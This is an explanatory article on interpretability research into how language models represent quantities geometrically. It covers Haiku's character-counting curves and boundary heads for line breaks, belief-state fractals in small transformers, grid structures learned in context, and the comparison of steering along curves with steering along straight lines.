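The count begins in the embedding table, where tokens of similar length have similar vectors. The average embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle with a ripple. Attention heads then have to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last newline.

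Gurnee and colleagues first describe how a single head could count the characters in a line. By default, the head attends only to the last newline, but each later token takes a small share α of that attention. The newline contributes zero to the head's output, and every other token contributes a fixed direction multiplied by the token's length, weighted by α. After tokens of 7, 5 and 7 characters, with α = 0.05, the output has a magnitude of 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. The output grows in proportion to the character count, but only along a straight line, and no attention is left on the newline after 20 tokens.

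In Haiku, several attention heads together compute the character count. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens.

- While it attends to the newline, it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters and away from 30 to 80.
- Once it no longer attends to the newline, it pushes towards 40 characters, which is about eight tokens of average length.
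- If the tokens it attends to are short, it shifts the estimate down, and if they are long, it shifts it up.

Other heads do the same with different switching points. The model thus estimates the character count from the number of tokens, then corrects for their length.

On average, each of these heads in layer 0 moves the activation along a nearly straight line. Their sum is curved because they move it in different directions at different points in the line of text. If one head moves the activation from (0,0) to (1,0) during the first 20 characters, and another moves it from there to (1,1) during the next 20, the path has a corner at (1,0). More heads with overlapping ranges make the path smoother. The curve comes from the softmax, which sets how much attention each head still gives the newline, since multiplying by the value and output matrices and adding up the heads are both linear.

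The five main heads of layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The layer 1 heads sharpen the estimate, and their outputs are already curved because they start from the curve that layer 0 has built. The researchers left MLPs out of this part of the analysis because attention affects the count about four times as much, so the account of how Haiku counts is incomplete, though probably not by much.

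### Rotating one curve onto another

The model stores a line's width at the newline token that ends it, on a separate curve from the character count. To compute how close the current line is to its limit, the model has to compare the two curves, which lie at different tokens and point in mostly different directions. The probe for a count of 50 is more similar to the probe for a width of 50 than to any other width probe, but Gurnee and colleagues report that even the highest cosine similarities are only about 0.25.

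Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, align the curves. When a boundary head's query matrix is applied to the count probes and its key matrix to the width probes, the best match between them has a similarity of nearly 1. Each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

A rotation explains why one head works for lines of any width. Take a circle with 150 positions, 2.4 degrees apart, and let the head turn the counts by 12 degrees, or five positions. For a count n and a width k, the score is

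cos(2.4° × (n + 5 − k))

which is highest when n = k − 5. The head therefore responds at 45 characters if the limit is 50, and at 95 if the limit is 100. In a rippled curve, the faster circle has to turn by 24 degrees at the same time, and a single matrix can do both. Gurnee and colleagues show that curves made of such waves always allow this kind of sliding, whereas an arbitrary winding curve does not.

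Researchers looked for this operation in calendar arithmetic and did not clearly find it. Haiku's weights do turn the curve, but only by a fixed amount and only to make a comparison, which is simpler than adding two numbers that both vary.

The rotation is linear, but the comparison is nonlinear because the score multiplies a query by a key and the softmax then exaggerates the differences between scores. This exaggeration keeps the ripples from causing false matches. If the right match scores 10 and a ripple elsewhere on the curve scores 2, the softmax gives the match almost 3,000 times as much weight.

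A single boundary head cannot measure the distance to the limit. Head 0, for example, has about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has sets of about three such heads, each with a different offset. Head 0's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters are left, head 1's when 10 to 20 are left, and head 2's when 5 to 15 are left. Each output is close to a straight line, as in layer 0, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, which supports their explanation.

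They repeated the earlier experiments on these two dimensions. Removing the dimensions made Haiku worse at predicting newlines but had little other effect. Setting them to represent a different number of remaining characters changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum".

### One plane for the decision

Whether the next word fits on the line depends on the number of characters remaining, r, and the word's length, w. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them for each value of r and each value of w from 1 to 15. Each set of averages forms a gently curved line, and the two lines are almost perpendicular.

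The perpendicular arrangement makes the decision simple. If the activation is (r, w), where r is the number of characters left and w is the length of the next word, the line r = w separates the words that fit from those that don't. If both numbers lay along the same direction, the model would have only their sum, and couldn't distinguish 3 characters of room and an 8-character word from 8 characters of room and a 3-character word. Any two different directions would avoid this confusion, but a right angle also keeps an error in one number from affecting the other.

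On real text, a plane fitted to these averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that in 91% of cases it ranked a random place that needed a newline above a random place that didn't. Some of the errors occurred because Haiku predicted a different next word from the one that actually followed, which the researchers had used to label each position.

A plane is linear, so one dot product is enough to read off the decision. Haiku also has late features that are active only if the likely next word is too long. These features need a threshold, so an MLP is the obvious candidate for computing them, but the paper doesn't trace the neurons involved. It also leaves open how the model handles words of several tokens. A more general method would shift the probability of every overlong word to the newline. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, since its predictions at the end of a line differ greatly from those for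 the same text without line breaks.

### Distracting the counter

If heads count characters from the last newline, something that draws their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Some of these heads also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. It may make sense to start the count there instead of at the newline.

Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads divided their attention between the newline and the "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. The same trick worked when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

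To see whether any unusual insertion would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat but left it as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", and more disruptive pairs tended to draw more attention away from the newline. This is a correlation, and such pairs may also lead the model to treat the text as code, which has different rules for line breaks. But the researchers chose "@@" because of what they knew about the heads, so its success is evidence for the mechanism.

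### Looking for the curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's activations, so they have looked for the same curve in models they can download. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and first checked which models could predict the newlines. GPT-2 scored only 12% to 20% at any size. Pythia scored 36% with 160 million parameters and 64% with 410 million, and the Gemma 2 models scored between 71% and 78%. Since GPT-2 XL does much worse than a Pythia model about a quarter of its size, Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training text matters more than scale.

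They then fitted a linear probe for the character count at each layer and applied PCA to the averages at the layer where the probe worked best.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
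| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The models that do well form smooth, ordered curves, and sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2 have features that each cover part of the line, as in Haiku. But the signal peaks in later layers than in Haiku, and three components are enough, compared with six in Haiku.

The design of the test may explain part of this. Every line had the same limit, so a token 100 characters into a line always had 50 left. A probe for the character count could therefore use the characters remaining instead, and the curve may mix the two quantities, which Haiku represents separately. Sinii and Balagansky also find that the curve in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 makes one turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the length of a line. Only a test with several line widths could show whether the turn depends on the limit. They reproduced the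 shape of the curve, but they made no interventions and didn't look for boundary heads, so their results don't show that these models use the same computation as Haiku.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an open model uses the curve. Llama 3.1 8B missed the correct place for a line break by an average of 13.5 characters, over line widths of up to 300 characters. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to bring the curve closer to an ideal helix, without training the model on where to break a line. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

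A better curve may not fully explain the improvement. Todd and colleagues trained the same model's number circles in this way for month arithmetic, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37.3%, so training for the shape must have also changed something else that the model needs.

### Other things to count

Gurnee and colleagues also found rippled curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of large tables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, using table positions, bracket nesting depth, code indentation and the size of numbers. For table columns and bracket depth, over 90% of the variance lay along a single direction. Indentation usually took two or three directions, and the size of numbers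 took four or five, in no clear order.

In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 differs clearly, so the single direction mostly separates text inside brackets from text outside them and barely distinguishes one depth from another.

Bassi and Tomar also gave each attention head a twist score. They compared the distances between the averages before and after applying the head's query matrix, and defined the score as one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models. A pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it scores zero. The score therefore measures how much a head distorts a shape, and it could miss a head that works like Haiku's boundary heads.

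*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies a closer parallel, in which a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Three heads in layer 18 attend to the part of the prompt that gives the length. Their combined output grows smoothly as the sentence proceeds and is largest just before the target. Several boundary heads together track the end of a line in much the same way.

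Heads that count may have other uses as well. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined how one of the heads that help Haiku measure the width of a line behaves on ordinary text, and found two other uses. The head connects the two halves of long words that the tokenizer has split, and it connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776. The connection between year tokens is strong only for the years 1000 to 1986, and nobody has explained why.

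Line breaks were also unusually convenient to study, because a short program can label every token with its exact character count. But Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes and patching. They were probing for quantities that mixed the position in the line with the line's width, and they didn't expect the width to appear only at newline tokens. They learned from the crosscoder's features which quantities to look for, and only then could they average the activations for each count and see the curve. Choosing the word "aluminum" involves no such numerical scale, and for that part of the task they have no geometric description and rely on the features alone.

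## Maps of what the model believes about its context

The circle of weekdays looks much the same in any prompt because it reflects what the words mean, but other shapes depend on the prompt's contents. For instance, a model reading a series of numbers can estimate their average, and it has to update the estimate as it reads more. Researchers call such an estimate a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for something the text never states.

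### Guessing a hidden state

A simple hidden Markov model has two states and prints one symbol at each step. In state 1 it prints A with probability 0.8, and in state 2 with probability 0.2. Otherwise it prints B. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer sees the symbols but never the state, so the best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each state.

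Suppose the observer starts at 50/50 and sees an A. Multiplying each state's probability by the likelihood of an A in that state gives 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives 80/20. The machine may then switch states, so the probability of state 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the new belief is 74/26.

Without the division, the whole update would be linear. The division makes it non-linear, because the total depends on the belief itself. If b is the probability of state 1, seeing an A changes it to

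b_new = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

This formula takes 0.2 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 to 0.94. It is not affine, because an affine map with the same values at 0.2 and 0.8 would take their midpoint, 0.5, to 0.72.

With more states, the belief is a row of probabilities η. Each symbol x has a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, prints x and moves to state j. The update is

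η_new = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

### A fractal in the residual stream

With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, pulled towards one corner. A second symbol produces copies of the copies, and the beliefs an observer can reach after many symbols form a fractal.

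Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal in a small transformer with four layers, a width of 64 and a context of 10 tokens. They trained it to predict the next token of a process called Mess3, giving it the tokens but not the hidden states that produced them. Mess3 has three states and three tokens. It stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and emits the current state's most likely token 85% of the time.

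The researchers then computed the correct belief for every possible input and fitted an affine map from the final activations to these beliefs. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which means the probabilities were typically off by about 0.02. The map has only 195 adjustable numbers for more than 88,000 possible inputs, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

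Three controls support the result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. The researchers also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but matched each input to the wrong point in it. A map fitted to the shuffled data sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

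For Mess3, an observer's belief state and the next-token probabilities carry almost the same information, so a model that represented only those probabilities would produce a similar picture. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a process that generates two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree, and then repeats. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits.

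The distances between the model's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model thus keeps information that is useful only for later predictions. However, the whole map appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, which makes a good fit easier to get.

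Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second task perfectly without storing its beliefs linearly, so a linear map need not be able to recover the belief. Training seems to produce the linear arrangement, at least here. They did not change any activations to see whether the predictions changed too, or study how the model computes the belief.

### How attention adds up the evidence

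Bayesian updating processes tokens one at a time, whereas an attention head takes in all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer trained on versions of Mess3 treats each token as separate evidence. It starts from the belief an observer would have without any context, works out how far each token alone would shift that belief, and adds up the shifts. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since.

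In the two-state example, an A shifts the belief in state 1 by 0.24, from 0.5 to 0.74. Each further step multiplies this shift by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The table compares the sum of the shifts with the exact belief.

| Symbols so far | Sum of shifts | Exact belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A, B | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| A, A | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| A, A, A | 1.09 | 0.86 |

The sum of shifts is close to the correct belief when the evidence is mixed, but it overshoots when the symbols agree, and after three A's it isn't a valid probability. Something non-linear has to correct it. In the trained transformer, the activations after the attention block formed a fractal that matched the sum of shifts, and the activations after the MLP formed a different one that matched the correct beliefs.

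The attention head's weights also matched the theory. Its value vectors pointed towards the three corners of a triangle, one for each token, and its attention depended almost entirely on the distance between tokens. If a Mess3 state moves to each of the other two with probability x, a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, which is 0.55 for x = 0.15.

When x is greater than one third, this factor is negative, so a token's influence changes sign at every step, but an attention weight can't be negative. As the theory predicts, a model with one head learned an incomplete map and made worse predictions, while a model with two heads learned the full map. The two heads made contributions in opposite directions, which together produced the alternating pattern.

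This account is much more complete than the one researchers have for addition in large models, but the sum of shifts fits well only when tokens are moderately informative about the state. Piotrowski and colleagues also describe how the MLP's correction changes the shape, but they don't explain how the MLP's neurons compute that correction.

### Several hidden states at once

Text depends on many hidden factors at once, such as the topic, the writer's mood and the language. Five factors with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief over all of them takes 242 dimensions. If the factors are independent, five separate beliefs with two dimensions each contain the same information. For example, if two independent coins show heads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the chance of two heads is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the model doesn't need to store it separately.

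Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a separate belief about each of several independent processes or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five independent processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in total, with nothing to indicate that a token had parts. In a model with four layers and a width of 120, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activations. Separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions to capture as much, and a joint belief would need 135. A model of width 480, which had ample room for the joint belief, also tended to represent the beliefs separately. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular, and the token embeddings were split into the same five parts before the first layer.

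Keeping separate beliefs loses information if the parts are linked. If two coins always land the same way, each still looks fair on its own, so separate records of each coin miss the link. The researchers created such links by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty links the five beliefs. The models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the models later added dimensions and predicted better, but with a little noise they kept the smaller representation throughout.

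This is one reason models might store features in separate subspaces, as the studies of weekday and number circles assume. Here the theory predicted the number of subspaces, their dimensions and the shape within each before anyone examined the representations.

### Estimating a bell curve from examples

Results from small transformers trained on one artificial process may not hold for ordinary pretrained models. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave one such pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be plotted as a distribution over numbers. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the one the list was drawn from. A hundred numbers are too few to form a smooth bell curve on their own,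 so the model seems predisposed to predict one.

Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The activations formed two smooth, roughly perpendicular curves. Linear probes identified which of nine means a list had with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for means close to those two, because the curve changes direction. Other models from the Llama, OLMo and LFM families showed similar curves.

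The task doesn't require a curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logit of the number k can be written as

kμ/σ² − k²/(2σ²)

because the softmax ignores anything that is the same for every k. If σ is fixed, this changes linearly with μ. Leaving the last normalisation aside, final vectors along a straight line could therefore produce every mean from 300 to 700 with the same spread. The curvature comes from how the model represents the distribution.

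The researchers also found that the effects of mean and spread don't simply add. When both change, adding the shift for the new mean to the shift for the new spread gives the wrong representation. This is weaker evidence of curvature, because the effects of mean and spread on μ/σ² don't add either. Raising the mean by 100 changes μ/σ² by 0.01 when σ is 100, but only by 0.0025 when σ is 200.

To see how the estimate changes, Sarfati and colleagues drew the first 1,000 numbers from a distribution with mean 300 and later ones from a distribution with mean 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. The mean of the model's predictions soon moved to 700, but their standard deviation first rose and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. In activation space, the point moved from the place for the old distribution, through a region of high uncertainty, to the place for the new one.

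Any average over recent numbers would show part of the delay in the spread. When 90% of those numbers are new, their mean is already 660, but their standard deviation is still 156. The mean and the spread can therefore change at different speeds without separate mechanisms.

The model adapted much faster than an ideal observer who assumes that the distribution never changes. After 300 new numbers, that observer would still predict a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of 196. But the distribution in this list does change, so the comparison doesn't show that the model departs from Bayesian updating in general. An observer who allows for change, as in the two-state example, would also discount old evidence. When the researchers switched between the two distributions several times, the model adapted faster at later switches, as if it had learned that the distribution could change.

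An independent reproduction on the same model recovered the two curves, the quick change in the mean and the slower one in the spread. It also confirmed that steering along the curve changes the mean with less effect on the spread than steering in a straight line. But it did not reproduce the original study's finding that the probe for one mean can be estimated accurately from the probes for its neighbours. The agreement was much weaker, even with the released code. The original study also reports that the set of probes needs fewer dimensions in the last layer than in the layers before it. This drop vanished with a different training method for the probes, so it may be partly a product of the method.

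### A grid of ordinary words

Numbers already have an order that the model knows from training. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can create a shape unrelated to the words' meanings. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited on a random walk between neighbours on the grid.

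For each word, the researchers averaged the layer 26 activations over the most recent 50 tokens. They plotted the first two principal components of these averages at several context lengths, including 400 and 1,400 tokens. As the walk went on, the points for the 16 words moved into the shape of the grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results, and so did other Llama and Gemma models.

To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy

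E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all pairs of words i and j that are neighbours on the grid

where h_i is the average activation for word i. The energy is low when neighbouring words lie close together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. The researchers also prove that if activations minimise this energy without all collapsing into one point, their main principal components give a standard method's drawing of the graph. They suggest that the model carries out some such minimisation internally, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

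When a model already represents a set of words in one arrangement, it can also represent a new arrangement given in context. Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model predicted valid neighbours on the new ring even though the old circle still dominated the activations.

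### Can the model use the grid?

In a first causal test, Park and colleagues moved the last word's activation to another word's place along the first two components. After this change, the model's top prediction on the grid was a neighbour of the new word 57% of the time, up from 17%. Moving the activation along three components raised this to 68%. The components therefore affect the prediction but do not fully determine it.

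*ICLR* takes the grid as a sign that the model works out the structure and then uses it. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so copying earlier pairs gives valid answers without any map. Removing these attention heads made the model much worse at the task.

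Such a circuit could also produce the shape as a by-product, because one of its heads copies information from each token to the next. For example, four words on a ring might have perpendicular vectors a, b, c and d of length one, so that every pair is √2 apart. If a head adds only the previous word's vector to the current one, the average for the first word over a long walk is a + ½b + ½d, since its two neighbours come before it equally often. The averages for neighbouring words are now 1 apart, while those for opposite words are still √2 apart, so the four averages form a square.

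The causal test doesn't rule this out, because moving an activation towards another word's average may make the induction heads look up that other word.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the grid for anything else. They reproduced the shapes in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, using lines as well as grids. The models reliably continued a walk when they could do so directly. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, even though the shapes were equally clear in both cases.

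In a second test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid. For a one-step rule, naming any word seen next to the given one would score 33%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule itself. The activations also reflected the grid less clearly at the words in the examples than during the walk.

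GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on lines but failed on grids. The two Gemini 2.5 models got nearly everything right when told the layout. Lepori and colleagues call the learned shapes largely inert, meaning they are present in the activations but play little part in later tasks. This fits the induction account, in which the map is a trace of recent copying that the model doesn't need to use.

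### From toy processes to text

The theory of belief states covers any text in principle, because a hidden-state process with enough states can generate any sequence of tokens. But the test that worked for Mess3 can't be repeated on English, because nobody can write down the hidden states of English or calculate the correct belief after each word. Without those beliefs, there is no predicted shape to compare with the activations.

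Another obstacle is that a full map of beliefs for natural language, or even for a realistic board game, would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, as Shai and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. A model must therefore compress the map, and one way is to keep a separate belief about each part of the situation. The Othello model fits this idea because it has separate directions for each tile. With three possible contents for each of 64 tiles, there are up to 3⁶⁴ boards, but representing each tile separately takes only about 128 of the model's 512 dimensions. However, the moves determine the board completely, so the Othello result shows that a model can represent parts separately, but not that it does so when it is uncertain about them. Shai and colleagues consider the same arrangement plausible in large language models but haven't tested it.

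The evidence from pretrained models establishes less than the evidence from toy models, but it applies more widely. Llama forms prompt-dependent shapes without special training, so these shapes aren't limited to transformers trained on a single process. The prompts were artificial, though, and Sarfati and colleagues note that a continuous scale to vary is harder to find in ordinary language than in lists of numbers. None of these experiments tests an uncertainty that comes up in normal reading, such as which of two people "she" refers to or whether a narrator is lying.

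## Steering along curves, and what sparse autoencoders recover of them

When Sarfati and colleagues moved Llama's estimate of a mean along its curve, the spread of the predictions changed less than when they moved it in a straight line. If this holds for other concepts, the usual steering method, adding a fixed vector, moves the representation along the wrong path whenever a concept lies on a curve.

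### Across the circle or around it

Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the logit for each day is 5 times the dot product of the activation with that day's position. At Monday's position, the model gives Monday a probability of 76%, and Sunday and Tuesday 12% each. At the centre, every dot product is zero, so all seven days are equally likely.

A straight path between two opposite points, such as (1,0) and (−1,0), passes through the centre, which represents no day. The arc through (0,1) stays on the circle. For two points on the circle separated by an angle θ, the midpoint of the straight path is cos(θ/2) from the centre.

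| End points | Angle | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring months | 30° | 0.97 |
| Neighbouring weekdays | 51° | 0.90 |
| Monday and Thursday | 154° | 0.22 |
| January and July | 180° | 0 |

The straight and curved paths hardly differ if the curve bends little between the end points, and they coincide if the concept lies on a straight line. Even the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, because its angle increases steadily. The model's predictions are less certain on the straight path, though. Halfway along, it assigns Tuesday and Wednesday a probability of 29% each, compared with 48% each on the arc.

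### One curve for activations, another for outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day is four days after Monday or how old Bob is if he is 5 years older than Alice. They recorded the last token's activation after layer 28 of 32, reduced it to 64 principal components, and averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer. They then drew a smooth curve through the averages, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months.

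They built a second curve from the model's output probabilities for the possible answers, plus one entry for all other tokens. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

where √p is the list of the square roots of the probabilities. Because the squares of these roots sum to one, every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common. For (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) it is 0.45.

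Wurgaft and colleagues ran three tests:

- **Distances.** They checked whether the distance between two answers along the activation curve is proportional to their distance along the output curve, and did the same for straight-line distances between activations.
- **Steering.** They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. For this they added up −log Σ√(p_i q_i) over the 50 steps, where q is the nearest point on the output curve.
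- **The reverse.** They chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them, starting from a straight line. They then measured how closely the result followed the activation curve, with 1 for a perfect match.

The first figure in each cell is for the curve, except in the last column, where it is for the path found by the search. The second figure is for the straight line.

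| Task | Correlation of distances | Straying of outputs | Match to the activation curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post about the same experiment, the model sometimes predicted something other than a weekday along the straight line.

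The method also worked on surfaces. When Llama had learned a 5 × 5 grid of unrelated words from a long random walk, moving the activation along one direction of a fitted surface changed the model's position on the grid vertically but not horizontally. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, activations for weekday questions with bigger numbers, which make the model less certain, formed additional circles that together resembled a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three circles still produced the days in order, with more uncertainty on each successive circle.

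### How much the match proves

Wurgaft and colleagues call the two curves approximately isometric, which means that distances along one are proportional to distances along the other. This is a weak condition for curves, because distance along a curve doesn't depend on how it bends. A straight wire and a coiled one of the same length are isometric. The correlation tests only whether the gaps between neighbouring answers are in proportion, and it can be high even when they aren't. If five points are evenly spaced on one curve and the gaps on the other alternate between 1 and 2, the correlation is still 0.97. The values of 0.999 for letters and ages are therefore weak evidence about shape. Surfaces are a stricter test because not every surface can be flattened without stretching. The correlation for the grid was 0.99, but the researchers used the grid's true coordinates to fit both sheets.

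Steering along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday should produce the days in order simply because the curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. Straight segments from each day's average to the next might work almost as well, since neighbouring weekdays are close enough together that the curve between them is nearly straight. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the curve only with the direct line from start to end, so they can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the smooth curve and how much from passing through the days in between.

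Steering at layer 28 also makes a match easier to get, because only four layers remain and the activation at the last token already represents the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, and that steering an intermediate quantity would be more interesting. In Llama's calendar arithmetic, the circle for the answer appears only after the model has done the addition, so moving along it tests how the model outputs a result rather than how it calculates one.

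*Single Token Geometry 04*, from the newsletter deepmanifold, objects that the word "manifold" is poorly defined, that there is no mathematical reason for the two geometries to match, and that the fitted curves are only traces of the computation that produces them. When its author asked on X for a definition, Goodfire replied that "manifolds are surfaces that locally resemble Euclidean space." This is the standard textbook idea, and it answers only the first objection. Goodfire's post attributes both circles to the cyclic order of weekdays in the training text, while stressing that the two geometries did not have to match. The critique offers its own theory of neural networks as the missing explanation but proposes no experiment to test it.

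The third objection is partly right. The averages for the seven weekdays don't determine what lies between them, and Gupta and colleagues found that representations of weekdays in ordinary text form seven separate clusters. The smooth curve between two days is the researchers' guess, and so is the output curve they use to judge whether an output is natural.

### A comparison that wasn't even

A more serious problem is that the two steering methods differ in more than their paths. According to the appendix of the paper by Wurgaft and colleagues, steering along the curve replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while steering along the straight line replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation. Keeping most of the original activation could by itself make the outputs from curve steering look more natural. The reverse test doesn't have this problem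 because both of its paths stay within the principal components.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) restricted both methods to the 64 components, using the same four tasks and the Instruct version of the model. The curve's advantage almost disappeared. Its outputs strayed by 0.1011 on weekdays, compared with 0.1014 for the straight line, and the line did slightly better on months and ages.

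Neither method steered the model well in this set-up, so the result doesn't show that the curve is useless. For weekdays, less than 5% of the steps on either path made a weekday the most likely token, and the target day had a probability of only 5% at the end. If steering barely changes the outputs, we can't tell which path is better. A fair test would replace the entire activation on both paths, which Oozeer and colleagues list as future work.

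They also propose a way to find a path without labelling the prompts or deciding beforehand whether a concept forms a line or a loop. The exact version measures the length of a small step δ in activation space as ‖Jδ‖, where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the square roots of the output probabilities. A step that doesn't affect the output has almost no length, and the best path is the shortest one by this measure. Because computing the Jacobian at every step takes a lot of computation, they trained a small network to approximate these distances. For the days of the week, the network's paths differed from the exact ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the end points.

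The learned paths did much better than the curve on weekdays (where the outputs strayed by 0.0085) and months, but worse on letters and ages. They also replaced the entire activation, so part of their advantage is unrelated to geometry, as Oozeer and colleagues point out. On ages, the learned path ended with a 78% probability on the target but visited only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the curve.

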